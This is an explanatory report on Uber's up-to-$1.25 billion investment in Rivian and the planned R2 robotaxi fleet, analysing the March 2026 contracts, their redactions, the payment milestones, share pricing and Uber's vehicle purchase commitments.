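# Uber's investment in Rivian and the planned R2 robotaxi fleet

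## Uber, Rivian and the agreement of March 2026

On 18 March 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber and the Californian electric vehicle maker Rivian signed contracts to put driverless Rivians on Uber's app. They announced the deal the next day. Uber is to invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian through 2031, and Uber or its fleet partners (companies that buy or run cars on its behalf) expect to buy 10,000 robotaxis. The robotaxi will be a version of the R2, Rivian's new mid-size SUV.

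The main figures come from Rivian and Uber's joint press release of 19 March, *Uber and Rivian Partner to Deploy up to 50,000 Fully Autonomous Robotaxis*. Uber committed an initial $300 million, subject to regulatory approval. The rest of its investment depends on Rivian meeting certain self-driving goals by set dates. Service is to start in San Francisco and Miami in 2028 and reach 25 cities in the United States, Canada and Europe by the end of 2031. The cars are to be available only through Uber. From 2030 the companies may negotiate the purchase of up to 40,000 more, which would bring the total to as many as 50,000.

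When the two companies signed the agreement, Rivian had neither finished the self-driving system nor started series production of the R2. In the contract, Rivian states only that it "intends to develop" the hardware and software.

### Uber's first attempt, and what came after

In 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The state's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber then closed its Arizona programme. In 2020, after years of heavy losses, Uber sold the unit for stock in Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving trucks. *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* (Mathews, 2026) gives this history as background to the Rivian deal.

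After the sale, Uber began offering rides in other companies' robotaxis. A passenger in Austin who orders an Uber may get a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company; in Las Vegas, the car may come from Motional. The partner owns the vehicle and supplies the driving system, and Uber provides the customers through its app. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, for years described the company as an "asset-light" marketplace that owned no cars.

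That began to change in 2025, when Uber agreed to buy up to 20,000 cars from Lucid Motors with driving software from Nuro. The Rivian agreement follows the same pattern. Mathews argues that Uber now takes on the risks of depreciation, idle cars and crashes, which it had left to others. Her headline slightly overstates the terms, since a fleet partner may buy the cars in Uber's place. Even so, Uber is promising demand for vehicles that nobody has yet built, which it did not have to do when Waymo supplied its own.

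### Rivian and the R2

Rivian, based in Irvine, made its name with an expensive pickup truck, the R1T, and an equally upmarket SUV, the R1S. It also builds delivery vans for Amazon and others, according to Chapman (2026) in *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian*. Amazon was an early investor in Rivian and its largest van customer. Rivian's framework agreement with Amazon Logistics dates from September 2019, according to Justia's *Rivian Automotive, Inc. Contracts & Agreements*. Quartr's *Rivian Automotive (RIVN) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 Amazon vans are now in operation.

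The other large backer is Volkswagen. Rivian (2025) reported a $1 billion share purchase by Volkswagen in June 2025 and put the value of their agreement at up to $5.8 billion. The two companies run a joint venture that develops electronics and software for cars. Rivian (2026) announced a further $1 billion from Volkswagen on 30 April 2026, after the joint venture had completed winter tests of its system. Rivian had therefore already raised money that it could collect only by passing a technical test. Uber's investment has the same kind of condition, although a driverless car is a much more distant target than winter tests of a car's electronics.

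The R2 is Rivian's attempt at a mass-market car. Production of saleable cars began in April 2026 in Normal, Illinois, and the first deliveries to the public were on 9 June, not quite three months after the Uber deal, according to Electrek's *Rivian (RIVN) Q2 2026 earnings* (2026). The R2 is not yet fully a mass-market car. In early November Rivian was selling only the Performance version, the most expensive one, as Kalmowitz pointed out in *Rivian Is Doing The Damn Thing* (2026). Cheaper versions, down to $45,000, are due in 2027.

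Even so, in its first full quarter the R2 outsold the R1T and R1S combined, and it also outsold the vans. Rivian delivered a record 19,248 vehicles in total that quarter and expects to deliver between 67,000 and 70,000 in 2026. 10,000 robotaxis would equal about half of that quarter's deliveries, and 50,000 would equal nearly three quarters of the deliveries expected for 2026.

People drive all the R2s that customers have received, and none is a robotaxi. At the time of the announcement, Rivian planned to add its third-generation self-driving hardware to the R2 in late 2026, starting with cars for private buyers.

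### The reasons the chief executives gave

RJ Scaringe, Rivian's founder and chief executive, said in the press release that the partnership would "help accelerate our path to level 4 autonomy". In the Yahoo Finance interview *Rivian CEO on how its Uber deal came together*, he said that he and Khosrowshahi had discussed versions of the deal for about a year. He said the difficulty was defining an agreement of this size with so much unknown, including how much revenue a vehicle would earn per mile.

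Khosrowshahi's stated reason was that Rivian designs the vehicle, computer and software together and controls its own manufacturing in the United States. He added that Rivian gathers data from a growing number of customers' cars and has experience with commercial fleets. All this, he said, gave Uber the conviction to set "ambitious but achievable targets".

Both men were speaking to promote the deal, and neither said much about what the work would cost Rivian. On the day of the announcement, Rivian told investors that it no longer expected positive adjusted EBITDA (operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items) in 2027, because it would spend more on developing autonomy. Mathews infers that Rivian may in effect be using Uber's orders and cash to help finance that work, which fits Scaringe's word "accelerate" fairly well.

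### What "Level 4" means

Scaringe's "level 4" refers to a scale that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published in a document called J3016. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and sorts driving systems by how driving is split between machine and human. Driving includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
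|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time and remains responsible |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue | Has no part in the driving |
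| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Has no part in the driving |

General Motors' Super Cruise is a Level 2 system. It steers and keeps its distance on mapped roads while the driver's hands rest in their lap, and a camera checks that the driver is still looking ahead. A Waymo car that collects a passenger in Austin with nobody at the wheel is Level 4. A Level 4 car has to handle the situation itself when something goes wrong, while a Level 2 car is designed to rely on an attentive driver, even if it goes an hour without needing help.

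The "set conditions" in the table are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system is designed to drive, known as its operating domain ("operational design domain" in J3016). Only Level 5 has no such limits. Level 4 domains vary widely in size. A shuttle that follows one fixed route at walking pace on dry days can be Level 4, and so can a taxi that covers a whole city day and night. A promise of Level 4 cars in San Francisco and Miami in 2028 therefore does not specify how much of either city they will serve, or in what weather. Winter service in a Canadian city would also require driving in snow and ice, which service in the first two cities would not.

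Uber and Rivian's contract defines an "autonomous vehicle" as one that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it and that meets Level 4 or 5 of the SAE standard J3016. Rivian has no obligation to supply Level 5. The contract also has a separate entry for "Level 4", but that entry breaks off at a redaction, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the parties added to the SAE standard.

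### Three contracts, with gaps

The three contracts are all dated 18 March 2026. Rivian made them public by attaching them to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice that a listed American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after an important event.

- Rivian's *Subscription Agreement* (2026) governs the sale of Rivian shares to SMB Holding Corporation, an Uber subsidiary, in up to five payments.
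- Rivian's *Master Framework Agreement* (2026) governs vehicle purchases, exclusivity and the deployment of the cars on Uber's app, for an initial ten years.
- The Vehicle Production Agreement governs how the two sides design, specify, order and build the robotaxis.

Launching a service in any city requires further agreements beyond the March contracts. The Master Framework Agreement provides for separate contracts under which Uber buys the cars, and for deployment plans that name the markets and divide the responsibilities in each.

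They are also full of holes. SEC rules allow a company to black out terms that it treats as confidential and judges not to be material, and Rivian did so freely, putting asterisks in square brackets where the words had been. Readers can see that the first payment is $300 million and that the other four add up to at most $950 million; the size of each of those four is missing. They can see that Rivian may not sell its Level 4 cars to Uber's direct competitors for a time, but the length of that time is missing, as is most of the definition of a direct competitor. (Anyone who opens the Subscription Agreement will also find Uber under the name "United", presumably a code name that survived the drafting.)

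The largest omission from Rivian's public filing is the whole of Exhibit A to the Subscription Agreement. Each of Uber's payments depends on a milestone being met, and the agreement refers to Exhibit A for the definitions and deadlines of all five milestones. A separate SEC rule permits such omissions, provided the company gives the missing pages to the regulator on request.

Rivian's own summary gives only one hint about the criteria, which is that some of the milestones require "proven autonomy quality". In October 2026 Scaringe was "very confident" of reaching a milestone worth $250 million before the end of the year, but he declined to describe the criteria when Reuters asked (Sriram and Roy, 2026, *Rivian says it’s on track for $250 million Uber funding by year-end*). People outside the two companies therefore cannot tell what the software has to do to earn the money.

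### A ceiling and a first phase

Uber agreed to invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian, a figure often mistaken for a firm commitment. Chapman's report for the Associated Press accurately includes "up to" in its first sentence, but the headline has Uber "betting $1.25 billion". Only the first $300 million, 24 per cent of the total, did not depend on later milestones, and it was still subject to regulatory approval and the usual closing conditions. If Rivian misses the four later milestones and Uber does not waive them, the investment will remain at $300 million.

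The 2028 date refers to the start of service in the first two cities, San Francisco and Miami. It can also be misread as the date when all 10,000 robotaxis will arrive, because Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026) described Uber or its partners buying 10,000 cars and offering them "starting in San Francisco and Miami in 2028". In the contract, the 10,000 cars are Phase 1, which Uber is to buy over a period that Rivian has redacted. Phase 2, of at least 40,000 cars, depends on a price that the companies have yet to agree on.

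The press release's forecast for the fleet is more modest than its title suggests. If Rivian achieves every milestone, the companies expect to have "thousands" of cars in service across the 25 cities by the end of 2031. They gave no figure for 2028. In October Scaringe described a faster expansion than the one in the release, from a couple of cities at launch to roughly 25 over about 18 months. If the service launches in 2028, the cars would be in all 25 cities by the middle of 2030 at the latest, though a city can count as served with a few dozen cars.

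## The five investment payments and their milestones

Uber is buying new Rivian shares through its subsidiary, SMB Holding Corporation. Rivian never has to repay the money, and SMB can later sell the shares. Uber itself agreed only to the Subscription Agreement's definitions and general provisions, but one of those provisions requires it to give SMB the cash for every purchase. Without that clause, Rivian would have had to rely on SMB's own finances, which nobody outside Uber knows.

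Rivian's Form 8-K (SEC accession number 0001104659-26-031794) outlines the plan. Rivian's executives gave the $250 million figure for the next payment.

| | First payment | Four later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $300 million | Up to $950 million in total, including $250 million for the next one |
| Milestone | Linked to signing the partnership | Withheld; some require "proven autonomy quality" |
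| Deadline | Withheld | Withheld |
| Share price | Average over the 30 trading days to 17 March 2026 | Average over the 30 trading days before the date on which Rivian meets the milestone |
| What SMB receives | Shares | Shares or pre-funded warrants, as SMB chooses |
| Status in early November 2026 | Paid | None paid |

If the $250 million is tied to a single milestone, as Scaringe's remarks to Reuters imply, $700 million remains for the other three. Three equal payments would give Rivian money as the work progressed, but if most of the $700 million came at the last milestone, Rivian would have to finance nearly all of the work first.

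### How a milestone turns into a payment

The first milestone involved no visible test of the technology. Claire McDonough, Rivian's chief financial officer, described the $300 million as "related to the signing of our partnership agreement" on the earnings call of 30 April, which Alvarez (2026) transcribed in *FULL TRANSCRIPT*. For the other four, Rivian's Subscription Agreement sets out a procedure:

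1. Rivian decides that it has met the milestone. The date of that decision also determines the share price.
2. Rivian sends SMB a written notice certifying the achievement and giving the date.
3. SMB checks the claim. Rivian must supply the information and access that SMB reasonably requests, but it may hold back highly confidential material, legally privileged material and anything that it has a legal duty to keep secret.
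4. If SMB is reasonably satisfied that Rivian met the milestone on that date, it sends a confirmation.
5. SMB pays and Rivian issues the shares five business days after SMB has confirmed the milestone and the remaining conditions are in place.

Rivian has redacted the time limits for its own notice and for SMB's check, as well as the text after the passage on SMB's confirmation. The position of that last redaction suggests that it covers a rule for an investor who disagrees or doesn't answer, but this is a guess.

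The visible text sets out a general process for disputes. The side with a complaint sends a written notice, the two sides have 30 days to settle, and either can call for a meeting of the chief executives. If that fails, an arbitrator in San Francisco decides the matter confidentially, so the public might never learn of the dispute. Either side may also seek an order compelling the other to perform, so Rivian could ask for one requiring SMB to buy the shares. SMB cannot refuse arbitrarily, because its satisfaction has to be "reasonable" and an arbitrator could overrule a refusal.

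### The other conditions

Besides the milestone, the payment requires that no court or government order block the sale, that Nasdaq (the exchange where Rivian's shares trade) not object to the new shares, and that Rivian's shareholders approve the sale if Nasdaq's rules call for a vote.

Certain statements that Rivian made at signing must also still be true on the day of each payment. One is that Rivian is solvent, which includes being able to pay its debts as they fall due. If Rivian ran out of money halfway through developing the robotaxi, SMB could decline to pay even for a milestone that Rivian had met. Rivian can still collect after curing a breach, though insolvency is not easy to cure.

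In the visible text of the agreement, a bad year of R2 sales alone does not excuse Uber from a payment. Rivian declared at signing that nothing since the end of 2025 had seriously harmed its business, but the parties left that declaration out of the list of those that must still be true at each payment.

The purchase also needed antitrust clearance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the federal competition authorities of large share purchases and wait before completing them. Rivian and SMB agreed to file within 20 business days of signing, by mid-April, and to split the fee equally. If they disagreed on how to handle the authorities, SMB had the final say. Neither side had to accept conditions in return for approval. If a regulator had asked Uber to sell some other holding, for example, Uber could have refused and the purchase would not have gone ahead.

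The same terms apply to any clearance the later payments need. A shareholder who has cleared one purchase may have to file again as its holding grows, so Rivian could have to wait for government clearance even when no one disputes that it met a milestone.

### The price of a share

The number of shares that SMB receives follows from one division:

shares = cash paid ÷ average price over 30 trading days

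For each trading day, Bloomberg calculates a volume-weighted average price, which is the total value of the shares traded that day divided by the number traded. Prices at which more shares changed hands therefore count for more. The parties then take the simple average of 30 of these daily prices. Each day counts equally, regardless of trading volume, and a single day's jump or slump has little effect.

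For the first payment, the 30 days ended on 17 March, the day before the signing, so the announcement could not affect the price and both sides knew at signing how many shares $300 million would buy. Benzinga's *Institutional Investors Added Over 70 Million RIVN Shares* (2026) puts Uber's new holding in the second quarter at 19,553,911 shares. Dividing $300 million by that number gives about $15.34 a share.

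The share price for each later payment is based on the 30 trading days before Rivian meets the milestone. The companies probably chose this over using the March price for all five payments because some of the later ones may be years away, and Uber could have ended up paying far more or far less than the market price. With a floating price, Uber knows how much cash it will put in, and the number of shares adjusts. The disadvantage for Rivian is that it has to issue more shares for the same money when its share price is low. At $15 a share, $250 million buys 16.7 million shares, compared with 12.5 million at $20.

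Uber got a better price than Volkswagen did in 2025. Rivian reported that Volkswagen paid an effective $19.42 a share that June, 33 per cent above the 30-day average of $14.56. Uber pays the average and no more. At Volkswagen's premium, its $300 million would have bought about 14.7 million shares instead of 19.6 million. (Volkswagen was also buying into a technology partnership, so the extra cannot be read as a pure difference in enthusiasm for the stock.)

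### How much of Rivian Uber would own

*电动汽车Rivian第三季营收22亿美元* (雷, 2026), published on 12 November, gives Rivian's closing price as $13.54 and its market value as $19.763 billion, which implies about 1.46 billion shares. As a rough check, AP (2026) reported a second-quarter loss of $833 million, or 63 cents a share, which implies an average of 1.32 billion shares. Rivian sold another 86.25 million shares in July, as it told analysts on its second-quarter call (Rivian, 2026). The shares it issued to Volkswagen and Uber during the second quarter count only partly towards that quarter's average, which explains some of the remaining difference.

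Based on a count of 1.46 billion shares, the first payment gave Uber about 1.3 per cent of Rivian. Amazon holds about eight times as many shares, 158 million according to Benzinga.

Uber's stake after all five payments depends on the share price at each of the four later milestones. The table assumes the same price at all four, no other new shares and no sales by Uber.

| Average share price | Shares for $250 million | Shares for $950 million | Uber's stake after five payments |
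|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 25.0 million | 95.0 million | 7.4% |
| $13.54 | 18.5 million | 70.2 million | 5.9% |
| $15 | 16.7 million | 63.3 million | 5.4% |
| $20 | 12.5 million | 47.5 million | 4.4% |
| $30 | 8.3 million | 31.7 million | 3.4% |

At the November price, the full $1.25 billion would make Uber a significant shareholder but far from a controlling one. The four later payments would increase Rivian's share count by just under 5 per cent, less than Rivian's July sale did. Rivian will probably issue more shares to others before 2031, and each issue would push Uber's percentage below the figures in the table.

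### Warrants and the 19.99 per cent limit

For any payment after the first, SMB can ask for pre-funded warrants instead of shares. A pre-funded warrant is a right to receive a share after paying almost all of its price in advance, in this case all but a tenth of a cent per share. If SMB took warrants for the 16.7 million shares in the $15 example, it would pay nearly all of the $250 million upfront and about $16,700 when it exercised them. It could avoid the second payment by accepting slightly fewer shares. The warrants never expire.

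Rivian gets practically the same cash either way. The warrant probably appeals to Uber because SMB could pay Rivian promptly and deal with the competition authorities later. A warrant carries no vote until its holder exercises it, and American antitrust rules treat exercising a warrant, rather than buying it, as acquiring voting shares.

SMB may not exercise the warrants if that would lift its holding above a specified level, which Rivian's 8-K describes as no higher than 19.99 per cent. The limit reflects Nasdaq's rules, under which a company generally needs a shareholder vote before it privately sells 20 per cent or more of its stock at a discount. Uber is unlikely to reach it. With 1.46 billion Rivian shares in existence, Uber would approach 20 per cent only if it made the four later payments at an average share price below about $2.80, which would be low enough to raise questions about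 Rivian's solvency.

### What Rivian may spend the money on, and when the payments stop

Rivian must use the proceeds to develop Level 4 hardware and software and to build them into its vehicles, "including for robotaxi applications". This wording is broad enough to cover Level 4 for private owners' cars, which Rivian also plans. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because Rivian would be spending heavily on self-driving anyway and can use Uber's money for that work while spending its own on something else. The visible text does not require Rivian to keep the proceeds in a separate account or report how it spends them. However, the restriction outlasts the agreement, so if the partnership failed after the first $300 million payment, Rivian could not lawfully spend what was left on van production.

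Either side may end the Subscription Agreement if the Master Framework Agreement terminates or expires, so the unpaid part of the investment depends on the rest of the partnership. Either party can end the Master Framework Agreement over a material breach that the other has not fixed within 90 days, over certain kinds of insolvency, or if a direct competitor takes control of the other party. For example, if one of Uber's rivals bought Rivian, Uber could end the framework agreement and cancel its remaining payments.

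Either side could also withdraw if there were a final government order against the investment or, within limits, if the other side failed to cure a breach. The first listed ground for termination is fully redacted. It may cover missed deadlines, since the visible grounds do not mention them, but outsiders cannot confirm that. They therefore cannot tell what would happen if Rivian reached a milestone a month late, except that the parties can agree in writing to move a deadline.

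Termination ends only the future payments. The visible text gives Uber no right to return its shares for a refund, so Rivian would keep the $300 million and Uber would keep the shares.

Uber may also sell the stock while the partnership continues. After any payment, SMB can require Rivian to register the shares with the SEC for public resale. Rivian then has 20 days to file, with some allowance for postponement. SMB declared that it was buying for investment, not resale. The visible text of the agreement contains no lock-up period, but Rivian redacted the entire last section, including its title, and that section could restrict sales.

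### What Uber has paid so far

Uber made the first payment, of $300 million, between 30 April and 30 June 2026. On the April call, McDonough still expected it "later this quarter". By the end of June, Uber owned its 19.6 million shares, and on the July call McDonough listed only the "additional" $250 million as still to come from Uber in 2026. The antitrust condition must therefore have been met or waived by the end of June.

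Rivian issued shares in exchange for the $300 million, so the money adds to its cash and shareholders' equity. It is not revenue or profit, so it does not reduce Rivian's reported losses. Uber has so far lost money on the investment, at least on paper. Benzinga valued the holding at just over $289 million, and at the November share price of $13.54 it was worth about $265 million, 12 per cent less than Uber had paid.

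In April, McDonough said that Rivian expected the $250 million later in 2026, subject to "milestones and conditions related to robotaxi development". In July, Scaringe said that Rivian was working towards its next milestone with Uber "at the end of this year". On 29 October, he told Sriram and Roy that he was "very confident" and that the timing was "right on time" against Rivian's internal plan. A week later, Tessier (2026) still described the money as awaited in *Rivian : 250 M$ d’Uber attendus et un R2 qui décolle*. The third-quarter figures published by 雷 are consistent with this, as they add an expected $1 billion loan from Volkswagen to Rivian's available funds but nothing from Uber.

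Scaringe was confident that Rivian would reach the milestone in 2026, but the cash could come later. SMB has a period of redacted length to check the milestone, followed by the five business days and then any clearance. Volkswagen's last investment gives some idea of the lag. Rivian (2026) reported that it had met Volkswagen's testing milestone in March, and the $1 billion arrived on 30 April. If Rivian meets Uber's milestone in the last week of December, the payment might not arrive until 2027.

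An announcement might lag as well. Each side needs the other's written consent before it publicises the deal, unless the law or stock exchange rules require disclosure. Every milestone needs new consent, even if the press release closely resembles an old one. Rivian could therefore have met the milestone and notified Uber without the public knowing.

### What a payment would prove

The $250 million milestone cannot require a finished driverless car if Rivian is to meet it this December, because the company does not expect to have one by then. Scaringe said on the July call that at the end of 2026 the car would drive from door to door while the driver keeps watching the road, which is still Level 2. In 2027 the driver should be able to look away, and Level 4 would follow in 2028.

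This milestone might concern the new self-driving hardware, which is also due at the end of 2026, or the car's performance with a safety driver on board. The only public evidence for the first guess is that the dates match, and there is none for the second. Rivian's phrase "certain of which" leaves open the possibility that this milestone doesn't require proven autonomy quality. Reuters called it an "autonomy milestone", but that term could describe a working chip about as well as safe driving.

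Uber is a better judge of Rivian's work than Rivian would be. It sees rides by several robotaxi companies on its app, can ask Rivian for data, and has to pay if it confirms a milestone. But the $250 million payment is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because Uber gets shares in return, and they may be worth more than it pays. If the 30-day average is $14, SMB is due about 17.9 million shares. Those shares are worth $321 million if the price has risen to $18 by the time SMB pays, and $196 million if it has fallen to $11. Uber therefore has some reason, unrelated to how the car drives, to confirm quickly when the stock is rising and to ask more questions when it is falling.

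Uber's other interests give it reasons both for and against letting Rivian pass easily. A public failure would hurt the Rivian stock Uber already owns, and Uber wants a source of robotaxis besides Waymo. But one of the milestones that do require proven autonomy quality starts a one-year limit for agreeing the price of the Phase 2 cars, so an easy pass there would bring Uber to an expensive negotiation sooner. The two companies can also waive a condition or extend a deadline without telling anyone. Outsiders would then see the same $250 million arrive whether Rivian had passed the original test, passed it late or been excused from part of it.

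So the payment would mainly be evidence that Uber, which has more information than anyone else outside Rivian, still wants to continue. It would not establish that the car can drive safely without a driver. That would require published results on crashes and failures over a great many miles, and the visible part of the contract doesn't oblige either company to publish any.

Missing the year-end target would be more informative than meeting it. Scaringe, Rivian's chief executive, knows the criteria and publicly predicted success with two months to go. If Rivian then missed the milestone, the most likely explanation would be that the work was harder than he had thought in October. A late payment alone would not establish that, since SMB's checks or a regulator could also delay the money.

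## How many cars Uber has agreed to buy

Uber has agreed to buy 10,000 robotaxis if Rivian first meets conditions that neither company has disclosed. As far as the public record shows, Uber has not yet ordered any. In March news reports, Bloomberg Government wrote that Uber or its fleet partners "will buy" the cars, and Just Auto called them an "initial order". Mathews came closest to the contract, describing a plan that depended on Rivian meeting "development and validation milestones".

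### Forecasts, options, guarantees and orders

A company can speak of future purchases with very different degrees of commitment:

- A **forecast** is a statement of what someone expects. Nobody breaks a contract when it turns out wrong.
- An **option** gives the buyer a right to buy, usually at a price fixed beforehand. The buyer may decline, but the seller may not.
- A **conditional guarantee** obliges the buyer to buy once certain things have happened. Until then the buyer owes nothing.
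- A **firm order** names the cars, the price and the delivery date. The seller can start building, and the buyer has to pay.

In their press release, Rivian and Uber wrote that Uber or its fleet partners were "expected to purchase" 10,000 robotaxis, which is a forecast. They described the other 40,000 inconsistently. A bullet point under the headline mentions an "option to purchase" them in 2030, while the body of the release mentions an "option to negotiate the purchase". An option to purchase would let Uber insist on getting the cars, but an option to negotiate adds little, since the companies could negotiate without one.

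Rivian's Master Framework Agreement is worded more strongly than the press release but has more conditions. Under Section 3.11, titled "Company Vehicle Access and Volume Guarantees", Uber "will be required to purchase" robotaxis. The agreement prevails where the two documents differ, because it can be changed only by a signed document that expressly states that it is an amendment, and the press release does not meet that requirement.

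| Cars | Press release | Master Framework Agreement | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2s that can later become robotaxis | Absent | "Up to" a redacted number | Conditional, and possibly only a ceiling |
| 10,000 robotaxis (Phase 1) | "Expected" | Uber must buy them once Rivian meets redacted conditions | Conditional guarantee |
| 40,000 more robotaxis (Phase 2) | "Up to" 40,000, by option | "No less than" 40,000, if the companies agree on a price | Agreement to negotiate, which could become a conditional guarantee |
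| Robotaxis that Rivian produces | Absent | Uber has a right to buy a redacted quantity | Closest to an option |

### R2s that can later become robotaxis

The press release omits the cars covered by the contract's "R2 Purchase Guarantee". Under this guarantee, Uber is to buy R2s whose hardware and driving system are capable of Level 4, so that they can be converted into robotaxis later. Rivian redacted the number of cars, the final date and the condition that Rivian must meet first. These cars are in addition to the 50,000 in the press release's title, because the contract describes the robotaxis as "an additional" fifty thousand. A fee schedule attached to the contract places the R2 purchases before Phase 1.

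Converting an R2 probably means adding equipment for taxi work. In the Vehicle Production Agreement, part of Rivian's *Form 8-K* (2026), the robotaxi equipment consists of the self-driving hardware and a second item that Rivian redacted. The convertible R2s would already have the self-driving hardware, so they presumably lack the second item.

The R2s that customers received in the summer of 2026 would not qualify as robotaxis, so Uber's cars can come only from later production. According to The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal*, Rivian had confirmed that the first production run would lack the Gen 3 platform, the self-driving hardware the robotaxi needs.

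Read literally, Uber could meet a duty to buy "up to" 1,000 cars by buying ten, so on the visible text alone, Rivian could not count on selling any particular number of R2s. Rivian's summary of the contract does mention "a minimum number" of vehicles, and a redacted passage may set a minimum for the R2s too.

### Phase 1: 10,000 robotaxis

Phase 1 is the firmest of Uber's purchase commitments. The number is fixed at 10,000 cars, and the companies seem to have settled the price too, because the Vehicle Production Agreement refers to a Schedule B for it. Rivian left that schedule out of the filing. It also redacted the length of Phase 1 and a paragraph after the sentence that gives the number of cars, so outsiders cannot tell whether Uber has to buy, for example, 2,000 cars a year or 5,000.

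Uber may have a fleet partner buy the cars instead, but Uber is the only company named in the guarantee. If a partner agreed to take 3,000 cars and then ran out of money, Uber would apparently still have to find another buyer or buy them itself.

### Phase 2: 40,000 or more, at a price still to be agreed

The press release gives 40,000 as the most vehicles Uber might buy in Phase 2, but the contract gives that number as the minimum. The contract does not yet commit Uber to a sale, because the companies still have to agree on the price and the exact minimum, which can't be below 40,000. The contract also includes a minimum for each year, but the number is redacted and the companies only "expect" Uber to buy that many.

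According to Rivian, the companies must agree on the price within a year after Rivian reaches a specified milestone, one of those that require proven autonomy quality. The deadline therefore depends on when Rivian reaches it, and the 2030 in the press release is probably just the companies' estimate of when Phase 2 will come up.

If they miss the deadline, a "Phase 2 Nullification Event" occurs. The framework agreement refers to the Vehicle Production Agreement for a definition, but none is visible there. That agreement's definitions are in alphabetical order, and Rivian redacted one between "Personnel" and "Recall", where "Phase 2" would go. Rivian also redacted all four of the event's consequences.

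Uber's duty to buy the 40,000 Phase 2 cars presumably lapses, because the name suggests it and the contract makes those volumes subject to a timely agreement on price. It is less clear what else would change. Four separate consequences seem a lot for a simple cancellation, so some may alter other rights under the contract. Nothing in the visible text ties the 10,000 Phase 1 cars to agreement on a Phase 2 price.

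Leaving the price open made sense for both companies. By the time they negotiate it, Rivian should know what a robotaxi costs to build, and Uber should have some idea of how much one earns. Neither had much of this information in March, as Scaringe acknowledged when he listed revenue per mile among the unknowns.

### How early purchases count

If Uber buys more cars than it has to in one period, the extra cars reduce the number it must buy later, starting with the next year. The total stays the same. The thresholds are redacted, so the figures below are invented. They assume a Phase 2 of 40,000 cars, with a minimum of 10,000 in each of four years.

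| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber buys the minimum | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Uber buys 4,000 extra in year 1 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Uber buys 13,000 extra in year 1 | 23,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The rule makes it safer for Uber to expand quickly, because cars it buys early count toward its later commitments. This puts Rivian at a disadvantage. In the last row, it would have to build 23,000 robotaxis in one year and might sell none to Uber in the next. The contract allows the companies to agree on a ramp-up period, which could smooth the start of production but would not prevent such a gap.

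### Conditions and exceptions

Both the R2 guarantee and the robotaxi guarantee begin only after Rivian's "satisfaction of" something that the company redacted, most likely the milestones in the Subscription Agreement. The framework agreement defines "Investment Milestones" and explains their numbering, but the visible text of its main provisions mentions only the fourth, in a clause about making the cars fit for import and use in their markets. A single mention would hardly need a numbering rule, so the term probably also appears in some of the redacted text. Mathews's "development and validation milestones" would fit this reading.

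If that is right, one technical success could both trigger an investment payment to Rivian and oblige Uber to buy cars. Uber's subsidiary would then have more at stake than the payment when it checks whether a milestone has been met. It would also matter whether waiving a milestone for the investment satisfies it for the purchases, which is unclear from the visible text.

Even after Rivian has met the conditions, seven exceptions can limit what Uber has to buy. All seven are blank. They might concern the cars' safety record, their running costs or the permits in a given city, but these are guesses. The companies assess each exception for a particular "Forecast Window", which suggests that an exception could reduce Uber's duty for one period without affecting later ones. The missing text may be the largest gap in what outsiders know about the purchases, because an exception for weak passenger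 demand would leave Rivian with little more than a forecast, while the guarantee would still be strong if the exception were for a serious safety defect.

If Uber cannot meet its guarantee because of something within Rivian's "reasonable remit", the contract requires the companies to discuss in good faith an extension, a deferral or some other change to the schedule. The contract's examples are manufacturing and supply problems, unforeseen safety or compliance issues, and regulatory delays, even though Rivian does not control regulators.

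Any new schedule needs written consent from both companies and approval from a steering committee to which each company appoints two members. If the committee cannot agree, the dispute goes to senior executives and then, if necessary, to arbitration.

### From a forecast to an order

The Vehicle Production Agreement is supposed to turn these large numbers into deliveries. Its visible articles and Rivian's summary give the outline:

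1. Uber sends Rivian a purchase forecast. It names the markets where Uber intends to use the cars, how many it wants and when, and the applicable prices.
2. Uber or a fleet partner issues a purchase order, which may also specify where in the market Rivian should deliver the cars.
3. Rivian builds the cars and has to inspect and test each one before it leaves the factory.
4. Rivian delivers them.

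Rivian did not file the exhibit that contains the detailed ordering terms. It would presumably show how far ahead Uber must forecast, whether Uber can cancel an order and whether Rivian can refuse one. It might also show when a forecast becomes binding. Manufacturers often treat the nearest months of a customer's forecast as a commitment and the later months as a guide. Rivian may do something similar, because both the exceptions and the fee schedule refer to forecast windows.

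Individual orders cannot quietly shrink the guarantee. If an order conflicts with the framework agreement, the framework agreement prevails. (Uber had used this type of contract before. Lucid reported signing a Vehicle Production Agreement with it in July 2025, which also mentions "designated fleet operators".)

### What the cars might cost

Uber negotiated "most favored nation" terms for a redacted number of robotaxis, which means Rivian must offer it terms at least as good as those it gives other buyers. For example, if Rivian sold similar robotaxis to an airport operator for $3,000 less, Uber could claim the lower price. Rivian redacted which sales count for the comparison, along with six exclusions. The clause will probably be worth little at first, because Rivian may have no other robotaxi customers.

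The robotaxi's price is secret, so the only public basis for an estimate is the R2's retail price. The cheapest version Rivian has announced costs $45,000. At that price, the 10,000 cars of Phase 1 would cost $450 million and another 40,000 would cost $1.8 billion. The convertible R2s would add to the total.

These sums are modest for a carmaker of Rivian's size. All 50,000 robotaxis at $45,000 each would bring in about as much as Rivian's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $2.2 billion. Phase 1 would be worth just over a third of the $1.25 billion that Uber may invest.

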